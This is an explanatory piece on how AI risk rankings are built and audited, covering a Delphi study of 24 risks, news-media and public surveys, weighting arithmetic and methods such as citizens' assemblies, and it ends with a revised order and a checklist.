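An organiser can fill every seat and change nothing. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warned that gender balance on the UN panel could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and quoted the campaign group ARTICLE 19 on the danger of symbolic inclusion. A few signs are visible from outside:

- The organisers invited people after settling the scope, so a union could comment on the chapter about jobs but not ask for one about data workers.
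- One person stands for a continent, or for all disabled people, and the organisers chose that person themselves.
- Company staff attend on salary, while community groups have to pay their own way.
- The final text mentions no disagreement. The UN panel notes that "no member endorses every point", but Tucker and colleagues object that it presents a smooth consensus without showing who disagreed about what.
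- Nobody answers the comments.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). The Global Digital Justice Forum, a network, had earlier asked for the scientific panel to examine harms to Indigenous peoples and other marginalised groups, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. The number of submissions does not measure how much influence they had. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the evidence it receives and its replies to experts' comments. Until it does, anyone who made a submission can ask the organisers to name one risk they added, reworded or moved because of what an outsider told them.

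## Ranking the risks again with missing perspectives included

The ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, is a good one to audit and redo because the researchers published their data and a long list of its limits. They collected the ratings between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026.

### How the experts rated 24 risks

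The 24 risks come from a taxonomy, or classification, that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built by sorting 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists into seven groups:

- **Discrimination and toxicity:** unfair discrimination, toxic content, systems that work worse for some groups
- **Privacy and security:** loss of privacy, weaknesses that attackers can exploit in AI systems
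- **Misinformation:** false information, loss of a shared reality
- **Malicious use:** disinformation and surveillance, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud
- **People's use of AI:** overreliance, loss of human agency
- **Society and environment:** power concentration, inequality and unemployment, devaluation of human effort, competition between developers, governance failure, environmental harm
- **Failures of AI systems:** misalignment, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, lack of transparency, harm to AI systems themselves, trouble between interacting systems

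Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Level 3, "substantial", includes 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Level 5 means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who put 50 points on level 3, 40 on level 4 and 10 on level 5 would give the risk a score of 3.6.

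After the first round, the researchers showed the experts charts of everyone's ratings, with anonymous comments and summaries, and let them revise their answers in October and again in November. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the others. Seeing the group's answers didn't always produce agreement. One expert saw that the panel had given low ratings to people's vulnerability to overreliance, and responded by raising several of their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

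The experts scored each risk under business as usual and again on the assumption that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it. These five had the highest mean scores under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, with 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
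| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power concentration | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Below 10% |

The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points. If the experts who rated false information had each moved five of their 100 points from "severe" to "catastrophic", that risk would have tied for first. Between 68 and 120 experts claimed expertise in each of these risks. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of each mean would be 0.06 to 0.09, which is larger than the gap. The study is therefore best cited as finding that the five risks scored about equally.

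### What the scores can hide

The average treats each step on the scale as equal, although the harm can grow a hundredfold or more from one level to the next. Suppose one risk is certain to cost $1 billion, which is "severe" and scores 4. Another has an even chance of costing $100,000 ("minor") or $100 billion ("catastrophic"). Its average score is 3.5, so it ranks below the first risk even though its expected loss is much larger, at about $50 billion.

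This may partly explain why misalignment missed the top five. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above the figure for false information.

"Catastrophic" also covers very different events. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would be $100 billion, even if society as a whole were flourishing. That loss counts the same as a million deaths on this scale.

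The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The researchers warn against combining the risks like this, because they didn't ask the experts for a combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also note that AI specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

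In a comment on Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the experts' answers would change if the question covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If the answers hardly changed, the experts might be blaming AI for dangers that would exist anyway. The study can't rule this out, so a new survey should ask both questions.

### Who and what the panel left out

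Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 91 were in North America and 76 in Europe, together 79% of the total. Another 17 were in Asia, 15 in Oceania, six in the Middle East, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. One chose "other".

The panel judged that AI users and people affected by AI decisions are the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and that developers and governments are the most responsible for reducing those risks. But panelists needed either two years of professional work on AI risk or three substantial research contributions, so a content moderator in Nairobi could not have qualified by describing how the job affected her.

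The form also left out harms to animals and AI systems. Its ten areas of harm included deaths, financial loss, rights and privacy. The instructions told experts to rate harm to the welfare of AI systems by adapting the human rights column. Many found this difficult, so the researchers omitted those results from their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. One of the researchers works in a university animal welfare programme, but inviting such a person changes little if the form has nowhere to record the harm they know about.

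Overreliance shows how much the form can matter. It came 8th of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by severity. One possible reason is that none of the ten areas clearly covers someone who stops thinking for themselves or replaces friends with a chatbot. Another is that everyone answered the concern question, but only people who claimed expertise scored severity.

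How the risks are grouped also affects their order. The experts' top concern, at 26.8%, was weapons and cyberattacks, a category that includes both lone hackers and national weapons programmes. The taxonomy separates disinformation (22.1%) from the loss of a shared reality (21.6%). If these had been one category, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many picked both, so it might have come first.

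Social-justice concerns rank much closer to the top in the results with mitigations. Five risks kept a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power concentration. The estimate for environmental harm is the least certain of these because only 34 experts claimed to know about it, the fewest for any risk. The researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined strict laws and another a few voluntary tests.

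### What the news emphasises

News stories can reveal concerns that experts miss. Journalists helped uncover the COMPAS scores and the Dutch scandal in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of childcare-benefit fraud. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries into the MIT taxonomy's seven groups. The table shows the share of each country's articles that mention three of these groups. An article can count more than once.

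| Country | Society and environment | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

A ranking based on South African coverage would put inequality, jobs and the environment first, while one based on British coverage would narrowly put malicious use first. The researchers suggest that South Africa's history may explain some of its emphasis, but acknowledge that they lack the local expertise to be sure.

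The same label can also describe opposite complaints, so counting labels alone can make two sides seem to agree. In the United States, right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets often meant that AI was biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets often meant that mortgage software turned down people of colour.

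In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same team used a different classification to examine 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of articles, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. African outlets mentioned societal risks most often (55.6%) and existential risks least. In Europe and the Middle East, 9.0% of articles mentioned existential risks.

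The researchers started with 12 categories but dropped six that the language model couldn't identify reliably. One of these covered structure and power, so power concentration may be missing from the results because the model had trouble recognising it. Even for the broad categories, the model's average F1 score was only 0.60. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, and a perfect score is 1.

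Both studies used only free English-language articles and ended in October 2024, long before the warnings and incidents of 2026. The larger one had no outlets from Latin America. An official can use such coverage to find harms to add to a list, or to see which subjects a country's English-language editors choose. It can't show the public's priorities, because editors prefer new stories with an identifiable victim, and it is an even worse guide to probability or severity. Environmental harm, for example, could still be a serious problem even though it appeared in fewer than one article in 50.

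### What people say when asked

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers using a list of possible harms that the Office for National Statistics had already shown to the British public. Both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The comparison isn't precise, because the researchers came from 92 countries.

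Jobs rank high in several other surveys. In August 2025, people in several Western countries rated AI's effect on 17 areas of life, and job security scored worst on average. But YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a net score of −56 in Britain and +10 in Spain, so the average describes neither country well. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that Australians worried most about jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The organisation campaigns for regulation, so there is reason to check its questions before relying on the answers. Wanyoike's *What worries people about AI* (2026) describes a global survey in which unreliability came first (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and people's autonomy (21.9%).

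People may notice more risks when the question is specific. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey about how AI might fail in particular settings. Respondents came up with a wide range of risks, although earlier research had suggested that most people know only a few.

Even a national survey can include too few people from a small affected group to show what that group thinks. If one person in 1,000 labels data for AI companies, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one data labeller, whose answers will barely affect the average. An organiser who wants to know what data labellers think has to recruit them separately.

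### How much weight changes the order

Suppose a group of security researchers and a group of office workers whose jobs AI is taking over each score three risks from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Group one | Group two | Combined, group two at 1% | Combined, group two at 20% | Combined, group two at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 3.45 |
| Misalignment | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.39 | 3.24 | 3.00 |
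| Job loss | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.70 |

If w is group two's share of the weight, the combined scores are:

- weapons: 3.6 − 0.3w
- misalignment: 3.4 − 0.8w
- job loss: 3.2 + w

Job loss passes misalignment when 3.2 + w is greater than 3.4 − 0.8w, which happens once w, group two's weight, exceeds about 11%. It passes weapons at about 31%. At 1%, roughly the share that African experts had on the Delphi panel, including group two doesn't change the ranking. Weapons rank above misalignment at every weight, so an official can rely on that part of the order without settling how much each group should count.

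The way the answers are combined also affects the ranking. The World Economic Forum asks more than 11,000 people to choose the five likeliest threats to their country from a list of 34. For a group of countries, it then takes a simple average of each risk's rank. If the two groups in the example were countries, weapons would have an average rank of 1.5, job loss 2 and misalignment 2.5. Weapons would come first, whereas job loss comes first when the two groups' scores are averaged equally. The results differ because ranks don't show that group two considers job loss far worse than anything else.

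Reweighting can't replace people who never took part. Raising Africa's weight in the Delphi panel to 20%, its share of the UN panel, would give each of the two African experts 10% of the total weight, 21 times as much as before. One expert's unusual opinion could then change the ranking. If neither expert rated a risk, there would be no African answer to weight. The researchers suggest reweighting as a future improvement, but recruiting more people has to come first.

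### Four rules and four winners

Even people who agree on every number can rank risks differently if they follow different rules. The next example, also invented, assumes that a unit of harm means the same for everyone and that the programmes cost the same.

| Risk | Chance | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Expected harm if the worst off count triple | Harm one programme would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
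| Weapons attack | 1% | **5,000,000** | 50,000 | 60,000 | 2,500 |
| Mass job loss | 60% | 100,000 | **60,000** | 84,000 | 3,000 |
| Biased benefits system | 90% | 40,000 | 36,000 | **108,000** | 3,600 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 80% | 30,000 | 24,000 | 33,600 | **12,000** |

Job loss comes first when the risks are ranked by expected harm. Ranking this way is the usual rule in risk management, and the international standard ISO 31000 recommends a version of it. But expected harm doesn't measure whether the people affected can cope with the harm.

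Ranking risks by their worst case puts the weapons attack first. This makes sense when recovery would be impossible, but, as with Pascal's mugging, it favors whoever describes the most frightening outcome.

The biased benefits system ranks first if harm to the worst off counts triple. In the table, everyone it harms is already badly off, compared with a tenth of those harmed by a weapons attack and a fifth of those harmed by each of the other two risks. Nobody can derive the triple weight from data, so an official who uses it should explain why they chose three rather than two or ten.

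The fraud programme prevents the most harm, because it would halve the problem it targets, while the others would cut theirs by only 5% or 10%. A funder should usually start with this column, since it shows what the money would accomplish. Tripling the weight of harm to the worst off here as well raises the fraud programme's figure to 16,800 and the benefits programme's to 10,800, so the fraud programme still ranks first. The benefits programme would overtake it only if harm to the worst off counted more than eight times as much.

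Ranking risks by ease of reduction is also biased towards problems with a quick, measurable fix. A government that always ranked them this way might never begin the slow work of preventing a weapons attack. It could set aside part of its budget to find better programmes for severe risks that are hard to reduce.

The Delphi study has no data for this last column because the researchers didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The figure for competition between developers drops from 16.6% to 7%, which may mean that experts think this risk is easy to reduce, but a figure that starts higher also has more room to fall.

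Many people also want a limit that no risk may exceed. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are at least 4,000 times higher than that standard. A limit shows whether governments are doing enough, but not which risks they should address first. All 24 risks in the Delphi study kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, so all of them would exceed a strict limit.

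### Delphi studies, citizens' assemblies and scenario writing

A ranking needs a list of harms, probabilities, and weights for the people affected, and different ways of asking suit each of these.

Scenario writing is most useful for building the list of risks. Organisers ask people to write a short story about how AI might affect their own lives, and researchers then extract the harms. A wheelchair user might describe a delivery robot that blocks the only ramp, a harm no panel of software engineers had considered. The method needs no technical knowledge, though people who write easily may dominate. A vivid story also doesn't show how often the harm will happen.

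A Delphi study is better for estimating probabilities, because experts can correct one another's misunderstandings and show how uncertain they are. It works best when someone can check the answer later. More rounds won't resolve a disagreement about whose harm matters most. If the panellists share a blind spot, their agreement will only make them look more certain.

A citizens' assembly is best suited to setting the weights. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they roughly resemble the population, then give them several days to question experts and debate before they vote, which gives them more time to learn than a phone poll would. Belgium held such a panel on AI, with 60 members, during its EU presidency in 2024. But organisers can influence the result through their choice of experts, and a lottery among Belgians excludes data workers in Kenya and people not yet born. People in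 small or distant groups need reserved places or an assembly of their own.

Whatever the method, organisers should ask about facts and values separately. If two people expect AI to replace most office workers but only one thinks this would be bad, better forecasts won't resolve their disagreement. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a survey in which academic AI experts and members of the public rated 71 short scenarios on how likely, risky and beneficial each was, and how good or bad it was overall.

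### A revised order

Nobody has yet run a study with all the missing groups, so any new order is provisional. The existing evidence does support some changes to the Delphi list:

- **Keep at the top:** weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power concentration. All three were in the panel's top five for both severity and concern, and all stayed above 10% with mitigations. Malicious use was also first or second in the news of all six countries.
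- **Move up:** inequality and unemployment. It stayed above 10% with mitigations, and jobs were at or near the top of the surveys of the public in Britain, Australia and elsewhere. Environmental harm should move up too, but with less confidence until more than 34 experts have judged it.
- **Rate again:** misalignment. The experts gave their answers before the security incidents of 2026, which might have raised its score. False information also needs another look, because its place in the top five depends on a tiny difference.
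- **Leave unranked:** harm to animals and to AI systems. A blank row is more honest than last place when the form gave nobody a proper way to answer.

This ranking is for a national government, and other users will need their own. For example, the panel judged health care highly vulnerable to overreliance, so a hospital might put that risk near the top even though it came 20th overall.

### Signs of a bad ranking, and a checklist

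An editor can often spot a weak ranking without redoing the arithmetic. These are the most common signs:

- It presents an exact order, but the gaps are smaller than the margin of error.
- It calls a risk "catastrophic" without giving a number of deaths, a sum of money or another threshold.
- It treats a cause and its effect as unrelated rivals. Competition between developers, for example, makes the release of dangerous systems more likely.
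- It averages groups that disagree sharply and doesn't publish their separate answers.
- It gives no date for the ratings, although AI has changed a great deal within a single year.

Someone making a new ranking can use this checklist:

1. Write down the decision the ranking is for, and the period it covers.
2. Invite affected groups to add risks and change definitions before anyone gives a score.
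3. Say whether the scores cover all harm of that kind or only the harm that AI adds.
4. Collect probabilities, harms and weights separately, and record who supplied each.
5. Publish every group's order, then calculate how much weight would change the combined one.
6. Try at least two ranking rules, and mark the risks that stay near the top under both.
7. Leave a blank where nobody could judge, and set a date to rank the risks again.
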